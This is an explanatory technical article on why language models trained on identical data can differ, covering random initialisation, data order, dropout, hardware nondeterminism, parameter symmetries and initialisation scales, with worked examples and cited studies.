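# Why the same training data can produce different language models: random initialisation and randomness in training

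## How a language model is trained and where chance enters

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights (or parameters), the adjustable numbers it uses to compute those probabilities. The weights start out random, and training changes them step by step so that the probabilities better fit a large body of text.

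Two training runs can use the same text, code and settings and still produce different weights, and sometimes models that behave differently. How much the models differ, and in what ways, matters for repeating a run, judging whether one training method is better than another, tracing where a model came from and interpreting what it has learned.

### One step of training

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then predicts each next token. For example, the experiments in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) use a small model with about 130 million weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At every position in a text, this model gives each of the 32,000 tokens a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the loss at that position is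 −ln p. The loss is 0 for p = 1, 0.69 for p = 1/2, and about 10.4 for p = 1/32,000, which is an even guess over the whole vocabulary. The aim of training is to reduce the average loss. Papers often report the exponential of this average, called the perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the average loss is the same as for an even guess among 20 tokens.

For each weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and all the others stayed put. The list of these rates is the gradient. A small move of every weight against its own rate lowers the loss. Working out the gradient over the whole corpus for every move would be far too slow, so the program estimates it from a minibatch (or batch), a small group of examples. In the 130-million-weight model a batch is 2,048 sequences of 256 tokens, or 524,288 tokens, and 5,000 such steps cover about 2.6 billion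 tokens. One update of stochastic gradient descent is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/|Bₜ|) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), summed over the examples i in Bₜ

where θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, Bₜ for the batch, ∇ℓᵢ for the gradient of the loss on example i, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A weight of 0.500 whose averaged derivative is 2 moves to 0.480 when η is 0.01. The word "stochastic" refers to the batch: another batch would have pushed the weights in a slightly different direction.

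Very large models are trained with the same loop. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its batches grow to 94.4 million tokens, so training takes at least about 350,000 updates. The learning rate rises during a short warm-up, stays at 0.0002 for most of the run and falls to a tenth of that by the end.

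Few language models use the bare update above. A common replacement is Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  and  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The weight then moves by −η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε). The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. DeepSeek sets β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95. For a few parts of the model, it uses a variant called AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. For most weights, it uses Muon, a newer method that updates a whole weight matrix together. Adam's division cancels the size of the gradient. At the first step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so a weight moves up or down by almost exactly η, whether its derivative was 2 or 0.000002. If a tiny disturbance flips the sign of a derivative close to zero, the weight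 takes a full-sized step the other way.

### Training as a function

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write the whole of training as one map applied over and over: θ_T = 𝒯ᵀ(θ₀; ξ). Here θ₀ is the initial weights, T the number of steps, and ξ everything random that happens along the way. With the data order written out separately, this says

final weights = 𝒯(initial weights; data in their order, other training noise)

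Once ξ is fixed, the result of training depends only on θ₀, so the same θ₀ gives the same result every time. Any difference between two runs with the same data and settings must therefore come from a difference in θ₀, ξ or both.

The program first draws most of the initial weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero, with a width that depends on the size of the layer, and sets a few kinds of weight to fixed constants.

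Chance also enters through the order of the data. A shuffle decides which examples share a batch and when each batch comes. The program also packs documents into sequences of fixed length, so chance can decide which documents sit next to each other. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, notes that most pretraining (the long first stage on general text) makes a single pass over the data. But good human-written text is running short, so researchers now study many passes over the same text. Min compared three ways of doing this with a 1.5-billion-weight model and one billion tokens. With batches of 512 sequences, the best validation loss (the loss on text held out of training) was 3.205 when the order stayed fixed in every pass, 3.124 when the program reshuffled the sequences, and 3.064 when it repacked the documents as well. In a single pass, the three methods are the same. Over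 many passes, giving up reshuffling to make runs agree would make the model worse.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step, used to be another standard source of chance, but not every model uses it. According to Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Drop Dropout*, GPT-3 still used it, Google's PaLM used it only in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), and the reports on LLaMA-style models no longer mention it. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained BERT and Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion weights with and without dropout, and got better results without it. Elhoushi and colleagues want to bring back one form, which skips whole layers at random, because it can reduce training computation by up to a quarter with similar or lower loss.

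After pretraining, many developers use reinforcement learning. The model generates attempts at a task, a scoring rule rates them, and the update makes the better attempts more probable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls this standard practice, after supervised fine-tuning and before distillation. The attempts are random draws from the model's own probabilities. Two runs that already differ slightly therefore generate different text and learn from it, so their training data differs even if they were given the same datasets and tasks.

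The last source of chance is the hardware. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers affects the last digits of the sum, and fast graphics-processor (GPU) routines do not always add in the same order. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. DeepSeek also adds some randomness on purpose. It rounds certain gradients to save bandwidth before its machines exchange them, and chooses at random whether to round up or down.

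### What a seed fixes

Most "random" numbers in a computer come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a program that makes the same draws in the same order gets the same numbers every time it runs with that seed. One extra draw near the beginning shifts all the later ones.

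A training program usually contains several random number generators. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for a widely used machine-learning library, lists separate ones for Python, the numerical library NumPy, PyTorch itself and the worker processes that load data. It also states that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across versions of the library, across platforms, or between an ordinary processor and a GPU.

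The word "seed" covers different things in different papers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning project, one seed sets both the starting values of the newly added weights and the order of the data. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports results over three seeds, but according to its appendix, the seed controlled only initialisation and dropout. It was not passed to the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs used the examples in the same order. The spread across seeds therefore measures different things in the two papers.

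*Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) controls randomness more carefully than most papers. It seeds the Python and PyTorch random number generators with a base seed of 42, to which each process in a distributed run adds its own number. A resumed reinforcement-learning run restores the generators' saved state. But the project left nondeterministic GPU routines on, and warns that a new run on another system may not produce bitwise-identical weights. Seeds do not control those routines, so Summers and Dinneen could only turn the variation off, which reduced speed by about 15%.

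The evidence is mixed on how much variation remains when every seed is fixed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that fixing three seeds (for initialisation, data order and random alterations of the images) was enough for repeated runs of its image classifiers to produce the same network. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reached exact agreement between runs on ordinary processors, but runs on accelerators still disagreed on some predictions. Both results can be right, because repeatability depends on which routines the hardware runs. In *LODESTAR* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train part of a question-answering system, the average score changed by 0.0010 in a rerun with the same seed, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0054 across three data seeds. The 0.0010 figure is rough because it comes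 from a single rerun.

The effects of the different sources of chance do not simply add up. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* trained classifiers for one pass through the data, varying one of three sources and fixing the other two. Each source alone produced 60 to 75% of the variance seen when all three varied, so the three shares sum to about twice the total. Fixing the initialisation therefore leaves most of the difference between runs if the data order still varies.

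### When the data do determine the answer

These sources of chance would not matter if training always ended at the same weights, as it does for some models. For example, suppose a model with a single weight w predicts y as w·x and is trained on two data points, (1, 2) and (2, 4). With squared error as the loss, the average gradient is 5(w − 2), so at a learning rate of 0.1 every step halves the distance between w and 2. After twenty steps, a run that starts at 0 and a run that starts at 10 are less than 0.00001 apart. Linear regression with any number of weights also has a single lowest point in its loss, provided that the inputs vary in enough independent directions. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate converges to that point from any start if training goes on long enough.

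When the training data lack variety, the trained model depends on its initial weights. Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly. The gradient always moves both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. A run from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and a run from (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5). Both predict 2 on the training input, but on the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.5. *Direction Matters* (2020) gives the general rule that gradient steps change the weights only in directions that the data span, so training leaves any part of the initial weights outside those directions unchanged. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of statistical theory, gives an equivalent description, that gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to where it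 began.

Different sets of weights can fit the data equally well even when training examples outnumber weights, as they do for both the 130-million-weight model and DeepSeek's largest, which get about twenty tokens per weight. This is because a neural network multiplies weights together across its layers. If a model computes a·b·x and the best fit to the data is a·b = 2, then (1, 2), (2, 1) and (−1, −2) are all perfect, and no amount of further data will distinguish them. In larger networks, one can also reorder the hidden units, the internal elements of a layer, without changing what the network computes (permutation symmetry). The loss can also have many separate low regions rather than a single bowl, and the starting weights and the noise affect which region a run ends in.

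Summers and Dinneen trained image classifiers repeatedly, changing only the last bit of one initial weight between runs. The linear models all made identical test predictions. With one fully connected hidden layer added, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points.

Training for only one pass over the data removes the other half of the guarantee, convergence. Suppose the earlier one-weight model has two training examples with the same input, x = 1, but different targets, 2 and 4. At a learning rate of 0.25, each step moves w halfway to the target of the current example. Starting from 0, the order 2, 4 gives 2.5 and the order 4, 2 gives 2. Many passes with a shrinking learning rate would bring both runs to 3, but a single pass ends before they converge. So even a linear model depends on the order of its data if it is trained on each example only once.

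The starting weights can matter, but they do not always. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats initialisation as a boundary condition whose effect on performance may last or fade depending on the training set-up. Its experiments use small image classifiers, so language models need to be tested separately.

### Four senses of "the same model"

Whether two runs gave "the same" model depends on what one compares.

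1. Equal weights: every number matches, position by position, in the strictest case down to the last bit.
2. Equal predictions on familiar text: both models give nearly the same probabilities for the next token on text like their training data. Equal average loss is a weaker condition, since two models can make different errors that average out to the same figure.
3. Equal behaviour on unfamiliar inputs: the models also agree on inputs that differ in kind from the training examples, known as out-of-distribution inputs.
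4. Equal internal mechanism: both models reach their outputs through the same intermediate computations, even if the parts sit in a different order.

Two models with equal weights are also the same in the other three ways, apart from small rounding differences when the models run. But models can match in one of those ways and still have different weights. In the model a·b·x, the weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the same output for every input. The regression models with weights (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5) agree on the one input they were trained on but disagree on a new one.

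In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn that agreement on one set of inputs may not mean two models are alike. The inputs may be easy, and models tend to differ more on out-of-distribution inputs. Models with similar outputs can also have dissimilar internal activity. But if two models give clearly different outputs, their internal activity must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference.

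Equal mechanism is the hardest of the four to test, because it requires deciding which internal differences count as harmless. Almost everyone ignores the order of the units. Many measures also ignore rotations of the internal activity, and some ignore any linear change that a later layer could undo. Klabunde and colleagues report the objection that measures of this last kind can treat practically any two networks as identical when a layer has more units than there are test inputs.

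## A two-unit network trained from different starting points

The effect of the starting weights is easiest to see in a network small enough to train by hand. This one has two hidden units and four weights:

f(x) = a₁·relu(w₁x) + a₂·relu(w₂x)

The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit has an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight a. The training data are two points, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the loss is half the squared error, summed over both:

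L = ½(f(1) − 1)² + ½(f(−1) − 1)²

The halves cancel a factor of 2 in the derivatives, so the same learning rate moves the weights half as far as it would with the full squared error. A learning rate of 0.5 here has the same effect as 0.25 did in the earlier one-weight example.

A unit with a positive w outputs a·w at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, so it can help fit only the first point. A unit with a negative w can help fit only the second, where it outputs a·|w|. Let e be the error f(x) − 1 at the point where the unit is active. The derivative of the loss is then e·|w| with respect to the outgoing weight a, and e·a with respect to |w|, the size of the incoming weight.

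### Why the units must start out different

Suppose all four weights start at 0.5. Then f(1) = 0.5 and the error is −0.5, so all four derivatives are −0.25. At a learning rate of 0.1, every weight moves to 0.525. The two units are still identical, so every later step also changes them equally. Training ends with all four weights at about 0.707, where f(1) = 1 but f(−1) = 0. Two identical units can compute no more than one unit could. Starting every weight at zero is worse, because each derivative then contains a factor of zero, so the weights never change.

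Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) described this problem in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, where they set out backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in layered networks. The correction that reaches a hidden unit is proportional to its outgoing weight, so equal weights get equal corrections. Their remedy, which they called symmetry breaking, was to start with small random weights. Shuffling the data does not help, since both units receive the same batch. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that dropout would break the symmetry, because it can switch off one unit and leave the other on.

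The units need to differ, and random numbers are just a convenient way to make them differ. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, built an image classifier in which nearly all the weights start at zero and all the features in a layer start out identical. It still reached 95.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, against 95.40% from a random start. Rounding differences on the GPU were enough to separate the units. With deterministic arithmetic and no dropout, accuracy was 24.79%. Hardware noise is not a dependable substitute for a random start, because on some machines the runs stayed at 10% accuracy for an unpredictable time before they began to learn.

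Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar (2021), in *ZerO Initialization*, replaced the random starting weights with a fixed pattern of unequal ones. Their image classifiers did as well as randomly initialised ones, and the standard deviation of final accuracy between runs was 20 to 40% lower. The choice of batches, the only randomness left, still produced most of the usual spread.

### Which side each unit starts on

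Now suppose both outgoing weights are positive. If w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, each unit is active on a different training point, where the error is a·|w| − 1. Both a and |w| grow when a·|w| is below 1 and shrink when it is above 1. With small enough steps, both products reach 1, and the network computes |x| with zero loss.

If the signs are reversed, the units swap roles. In the order (a₁, w₁, a₂, w₂), one run might end at (1, 1, 1, −1) and another at (1, −1, 1, 1). These networks give the same output for every input, but averaging their weights gives (1, 0, 1, 0), a network that always outputs 0. This is one reason researchers often align the units of large networks before comparing or averaging them.

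If w₁ and w₂ are both positive, neither unit responds at x = −1. The network outputs 0 there, an error of −1, but relu is flat below zero, so small changes to the weights don't affect the output and the gradient from that point is zero. The network never learns the second point, and its loss cannot fall below 0.5. A tiny difference in the starting weights can determine whether this happens. When a₁, a₂ and w₂ all start at 0.5, the network learns both points if w₁ starts at −0.001 but only one if w₁ starts at 0.001.

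If each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, the two-unit network fails half the time. With h units, the chance that all of them start on the same side is 2 · (1/2)ʰ = 2^(1−h), which is 1 in 512 for ten units and about 1 in 524,000 for twenty. The number of equivalent solutions also grows rapidly with width, because any solution with h different units can have them in h! orders, or 3,628,800 for ten units. The counts multiply across hidden layers, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes, so two layers of ten units have at least 13 trillion equivalent solutions. Training a wider network is therefore much more likely to find a good function, but two runs are much less likely to end with the same weights.

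With more than two units, some share a side, and their starting weights also determine how much each contributes. Suppose two units on the positive side start at a = w = 0.5 and a = w = 0.1. Very small gradient steps multiply all four weights by the same factor, so the first unit still contributes 25 times as much as the second after training.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained small networks hundreds of times on the exclusive-or task (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1) and saw far fewer failures than this example might suggest. Only two runs got stuck, both with two hidden units. Their units used a smooth S-shaped function whose slope is never exactly zero, so no example lost its gradient completely.

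The earlier work had also started with small weights. *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, by Kolen and Pollack, repeated the task with different ranges of starting weights. Failures were rare when the weights began between −0.5 and 0.5, but rose from 5% to 50% of runs as the limit went from 2 to 4. Kolen and Pollack then mapped the outcome over planes of starting weights, using 40,000 runs per map. A map like this for the two-unit relu network has four quadrants, two where training succeeds and two where it fails, but their maps had intricate, fractal-like borders, and nearly equal starting weights could lead to quite different networks. They attributed this partly to the many equivalent orderings of the hidden units, each of which is reached from some of the starting points. Their exclusive-or maps used learning rates around 3, far higher than the 0.25 to 0.5 common in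 the earlier work, so smaller steps may well give smoother borders.

### One function, many pairs of weights

Like the earlier model a·b·x, a single unit fitting a single point has many solutions, since it needs only a·w = 1. Multiplying w by any positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves the output unchanged. This property, called rescaling symmetry, holds because relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for positive c. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that it fails for S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, whereas permutation symmetry holds for any choice of function.

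The data cannot choose between these pairs, but the start can. Imagine gradient descent with steps so small that the weights move continuously, known as gradient flow. With e = a·w − 1, the two weights obey

da/dt = −e·w  and  dw/dt = −e·a

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2w gives the rates of change of the squares:

d(a²)/dt = −2e·a·w = d(w²)/dt

Both squares change at the same rate, so a² − w² stays constant during training. A run from (0.5, 0.5) has a difference of 0 and must end at (1, 1), where a = w and a·w = 1. A run from (1.5, 0.1) has a difference of 2.25 − 0.01 = 2.24. The only positive pair with that difference and a product of 1 is about (1.62, 0.62), which fits the training data perfectly, as (1, 1) does.

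Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved the general law that when a deep relu network is trained by gradient flow, the sum of the squares of any hidden unit's incoming weights minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights stays constant. This holds for any data and any differentiable loss. If the weights start small, these differences remain small throughout training, which helps explain why the weights in different layers tend to have similar overall sizes after training.

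The conserved quantity can also determine which function the network learns. Suppose that a unit on the positive side starts with a negative outgoing weight, at a = −0.2 and w = 0.5. The gradient raises a and lowers w. Since w² − a² stays at 0.21, w can never reach zero, so a passes through zero and the unit goes on to fit its point. If the unit instead starts at a = −0.5 and w = 0.2, a² − w² stays at 0.21, so w reaches zero first and the unit switches off.

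In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) extended these laws to transformers, the networks behind most language models. They found similar constants in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. Their analysis of the full transformer leaves out the normalisation layers that real models contain, so it describes a simplified language model.

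### How the trace of the start fades

Real training takes finite steps, which gradually shrink the difference a² − w². For the one-unit problem, expanding the squares after one update shows that each step multiplies this difference by exactly 1 − η²e², where η is the learning rate and e is the error. At η = 0.1, a run from (1.5, 0.1) reduces the difference only from 2.24 to 2.20. Marcotte and colleagues give a similar general bound for stochastic gradient descent: at a fixed learning rate, the drift grows at most in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the learning rate, provided the gradients stay bounded.

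Large steps have a much greater effect on which solution training reaches. The curvature of the loss across the line of perfect fits is a² + w², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 3 at (1.62, 0.62). Gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η. At a step size of η = 0.8 that limit is 2.5, so it cannot settle at the second solution, and the run from (1.5, 0.1) bounces to about (1.10, 0.91) instead. According to *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026), neural network training commonly reaches the point where the largest curvature is about 2/η and the weights oscillate.

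Weight decay removes the difference more directly. It adds a pull of strength λ towards zero on every weight:

da/dt = −e·w − λa  and  dw/dt = −e·a − λw

The error terms cancel as before, which leaves

d(a² − w²)/dt = −2λ(a² − w²),  so  a² − w² = (a₀² − w₀²)·exp(−2λt)

where a₀ and w₀ are the starting weights. With λ = 0.01, the difference halves every 35 units of time, or about 350 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Every positive start then leads to the same balanced pair, at the price of a slightly worse fit, with a·w = 0.99 instead of 1.

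Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derived this exponential for larger networks, with a correction for finite learning rates. Their predictions closely matched the training of VGG-16, an image classifier. The imbalance can fade slowly. At the learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001 that they used in one run, the exponential takes 50,000 steps to fall to 37% of its starting value, so a shorter run would keep much of its initial imbalance.

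*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) describes weight decay as the only restoring force along directions that leave the predictions unchanged. That is true of its continuous model, but finite steps can also provide a restoring force when examples have conflicting targets. Suppose two examples at x = 1 have targets of 0.5 and 1.5. No weights fit both, so the errors never vanish and each update shrinks a² − w². At a learning rate of 0.1, a thousand updates reduce it to less than a tenth of its starting value without weight decay.

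The training method matters too. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each derivative, so every weight moves at the same speed. With one unit, this keeps |a| − |w| constant instead of the difference of squares. In larger two-layer linear networks, they found no conserved quantity in numerical tests. The table compares five runs that all start from a = 1.5 and w = 0.1.

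| Training method | Final a | Final w | Final a² − w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1.62 | 0.62 | 2.24 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 2.20 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Simplified Adam, very small steps | 1.92 | 0.52 | 3.42 |
| Gradient flow with weight decay 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0 |

### The order of the data

In the two-unit network, data order makes no difference if the units start on opposite sides, because each point changes only its own unit. Order does matter when examples change the same weights.

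As in the earlier one-weight example, a single pass through the same data can end at different weights if the order of the examples changes. With loss ½(w − y)², a learning rate of 0.5, a starting weight of 0 and targets y of 0 and 1, the weight ends at 0.5 if the 1 comes last and at 0.25 if the 0 comes last. For any learning rate η, the two final weights differ by η² times the difference between the targets.

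More passes do not close this gap if the learning rate stays the same. Each pass keeps only a quarter of the starting weight's contribution, so the starting weight soon stops mattering. But the most recent example always has more influence, so the weight at the end of each pass settles at 2/3 for the order 0, 1 and at 1/3 for the order 1, 0. The best fit is 1/2. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that updating after every example departs from true gradient descent, but only negligibly if the learning rate is small enough. Here, a rate of 0.01 shrinks the lasting gap from 0.33 to about 0.005.

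### Differences that change the function

Some of these differences, such as swapping the units or rescaling one of them, change the weights but not the output for any input. Others change the output too. A run with both units on the same side gets x = −1 wrong, and training on the data in two different orders can leave a weight at different values and so give different predictions.

Two networks can also fit the training data equally well but give different outputs elsewhere. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes parameter changes that preserve the output everywhere from those that preserve it only on particular data. Removing the point (−1, 1) from the training set gives an example of the second kind. A unit with negative w now gets no gradient and keeps its starting weights. If it starts at (0.5, −0.5), the trained network outputs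 0.25 at x = −1, and if it starts at (1.5, −0.1), the output is 0.15. Both networks can fit the remaining point perfectly, but their predictions at x = −1 come entirely from the initialisation.

Two networks that compute the same function may respond differently to more training. For example, the one-unit solutions (1, 1) and (1.62, 0.62) both output 1 at x = 1. If the target there changes to 2, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the first network's output to 1.21 and the second's to 1.31. The results differ because rescaling the weights changed the gradient, even though it left the output the same. Reordering the units has no such effect, because each unit still receives the same update in its new position.

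## What a transformer computes before it has seen any data

The signs and sizes of four starting weights determined what the two-unit network could learn. In a language model, the seed determines the individual starting weights, but the developer chooses the width (standard deviation) of the bell curve they are drawn from. That width has to suit the size of the network, or training may fail.

### How wide the bell curve should be

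A hidden unit with n incoming connections (its fan-in) computes the sum

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the weights are independent draws with mean zero. Each term then has variance Var(w)·E[x²], where E[x²] is the average squared input. The variances of the terms add up, so

Var(y) = n · Var(w) · E[x²]

In a stack of linear layers, the signal keeps its size from one layer to the next if the weights have a variance of 1/n, or a standard deviation of 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. A ReLU between layers sets half the values to zero on average, which halves the mean square. Doubling the variance of the weights to 2/n makes up for this.

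Small errors in the scale of the initial weights matter because they multiply from layer to layer. In linear layers of 100 units, weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 keep the signal at about the same size. At 0.2 the signal doubles at every layer, so after 50 layers it has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. At 0.05 it shrinks by the same factor. Even weights that are only 10% too large inflate the signal by a factor of nearly 14,000 over 100 layers. Gradients travel back through the same weights, so they explode or vanish too.

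*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) derived the 2/n rule for setting the scale of the starting weights in image classifiers. An older rule, known as Xavier initialisation, used 1/n and did not account for the relu, so signals shrank by a factor of √2 per layer, or a factor of about 33,000 over 30 layers. A 30-layer network made no progress with the older rule but learned with the new one. Both rules worked at 22 layers, and in a 14-layer network the final error was almost the same, 33.90% against 33.82%.

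### What language models use

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. Each block adds two updates to this list, one from attention and one from an MLP, a small network with one hidden layer that processes each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Before computing each update, the block normalises its input to a standard size, so a poorly chosen scale does not compound as it does in a plain stack of layers.

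The updates still accumulate. A model with L blocks adds 2L of them, and if each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 2L. In GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI offset this growth by dividing the starting weights of the layers that write to the residual stream by √(2L). *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) uses the same correction and explains that it keeps the total variance about the same at any depth, because independent updates with mean zero are uncorrelated on average. GPT-2's other weights started with a standard deviation of 0.02. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) uses these settings to rebuild the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 blocks, so the weights that write to the residual stream start with a standard deviation of 0.02/√24, or about 0.004.

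The 0.02 does not depend on width, and equals 1/√n only when n is 2,500. Some recent developers have kept it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an open family of language models, uses 0.02 for every weight. Others reduce the standard deviation as the width d grows. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) sets it to 0.5/√d and discards draws more than three standard deviations from zero. It notes that at a width of 7,168 this gives 0.006, the value DeepSeek-V3 used. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) uses 1/√(2.5d) inside the blocks and a larger 1/√d for the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. *ArchSpace* (2026) starts from the same 1/√(2.5d) and also corrects for depth.

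| Model or report | Standard deviation inside blocks | At width 768 | At width 7,168 | Layers that write to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.020 | divided by √(2L) |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.020 | no change |
| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | 0.5/√d | 0.018 | 0.006 | no change |
| *Loop the Loopies!* | 1/√(2.5d) | 0.023 | 0.007 | no change |
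| *ArchSpace* | 1/√(2.5d) | 0.023 | 0.007 | divided by √L |

The rules nearly agree at the width of the smallest GPT-2 but differ by a factor of three at DeepSeek's width. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) warns that keeping the same standard deviation as a network gets wider can push it into a different training regime and cause unexpected failures. In the OLMo 2 developers' comparison, however, a fixed standard deviation of 0.02 kept signals and gradients closer to a constant size across layers than their previous rule, which scaled with width. The previous rule also shrank some weights from layer to layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

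### The favourite tokens of untrained models

A transformer with random weights can already favour some tokens over others. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained transformers 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded which token each model ranked as most likely to come next. With about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, an even spread would put each token first in 0.002% of sequences. In a GPT-2 design with 1.2 billion weights, one token came first in up to 10.20% of sequences.

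The table gives the token that ranked first most often in each test and the share of sequences where it ranked first. The two small models each have 12 layers and a width of 768.

| Untrained model | Seed | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 1.2 billion weights | 42 | 23062 (3.95%) | 23062 (6.20%) | 23062 (6.35%) |
| GPT-2 design, 1.2 billion weights | 43 | 20694 (5.20%) | 20694 (7.45%) | 20694 (10.20%) |
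| Small GPT-2 design | 42 | 6336 (2.60%) | 30425 (4.85%) | 666 (5.20%) |
| Small GPT-2 design | 43 | 7328 (3.00%) | 7328 (5.25%) | 7328 (6.75%) |
| Small LLaMA-2 design | 42 | 18219 (0.06%) | 19647 (0.06%) | 11048 (0.07%) |
| Small LLaMA-2 design | 43 | 6479 (0.09%) | 17743 (0.06%) | 21436 (0.07%) |

Li and colleagues gave both seeds of each design the same input and output layers, so the different favourite tokens must come from the random weights inside the blocks. In the larger model, each seed had its own favourite, which was the same across all lengths. But the small GPT-2 with seed 42 had a different favourite at each length.

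The LLaMA-2 results are much weaker. A share of 0.06% is six sequences out of 10,000, and chance alone would typically give a top count of four or five. Li and colleagues describe the preference as robust across architectures, but the LLaMA-2 results give that claim little support.

The percentages measure how often a token ranks first, not the probability it receives. Untrained models spread probability thinly across many tokens. By a rough calculation from its starting weights, the 1.2-billion-weight model gives its top-ranked token a probability of less than 0.1%. Ranking the same token first very often therefore makes almost no difference to the loss at the start of training.

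### How random weights produce a favourite

The preference begins in the MLPs. Take two unrelated inputs to a random layer. Before the activation function, their values at each hidden unit are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the two lists of values point in unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing the same way and 0 for lists at right angles, is about 0. After a relu, no value is negative. For values from a standard bell curve, the average output is now 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and the average squared output is 1/2. The similarity of the two outputs is therefore

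(1/√(2π))² / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

Two inputs that had a similarity of 0 now point partly in the same direction, which the random weights determine. A second layer raises their similarity to 0.49, and with more layers it approaches 1. If the activation function is symmetric around zero, such as tanh, positive and negative outputs cancel and the similarity stays at 0.

Attention strengthens the effect. In an untrained model, it gives nearly equal weight to every earlier position, so its output is close to a plain average. Suppose it averages T representations that have already passed through one relu layer. Scaled to unit length, each has a shared part with squared length 1/π and an individual part with squared length 1 − 1/π. Averaging leaves the shared part intact but divides the squared length of the individual part by T. The similarity between the averages of two different sequences is then

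(1/π) / (1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T) = T / (T + π − 1)

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. Li and colleagues measured the same value in a simplified network. This helps explain why longer sequences gave stronger favourites.

Complete transformers show less of this because the residual stream carries the original input along with the updates. In a 12-layer GPT-2 design, the similarity between the final representations of different sequences was 0.46. It fell to 0.25 without attention. With only attention, it was about 0.0001, and there were no favourite tokens.

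The scale of the starting weights matters here too. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of relu that is almost a straight line near zero and so has little effect on small values. Normalised inputs have a standard deviation of about 1, and 768 random weights of size 0.02 turn them into values with a standard deviation of 0.02·√768, or 0.55, which is wide enough to reach the curved part of GELU. Without normalisation, Li and colleagues found a standard deviation of only about 0.011, a range in which GELU is nearly symmetric.

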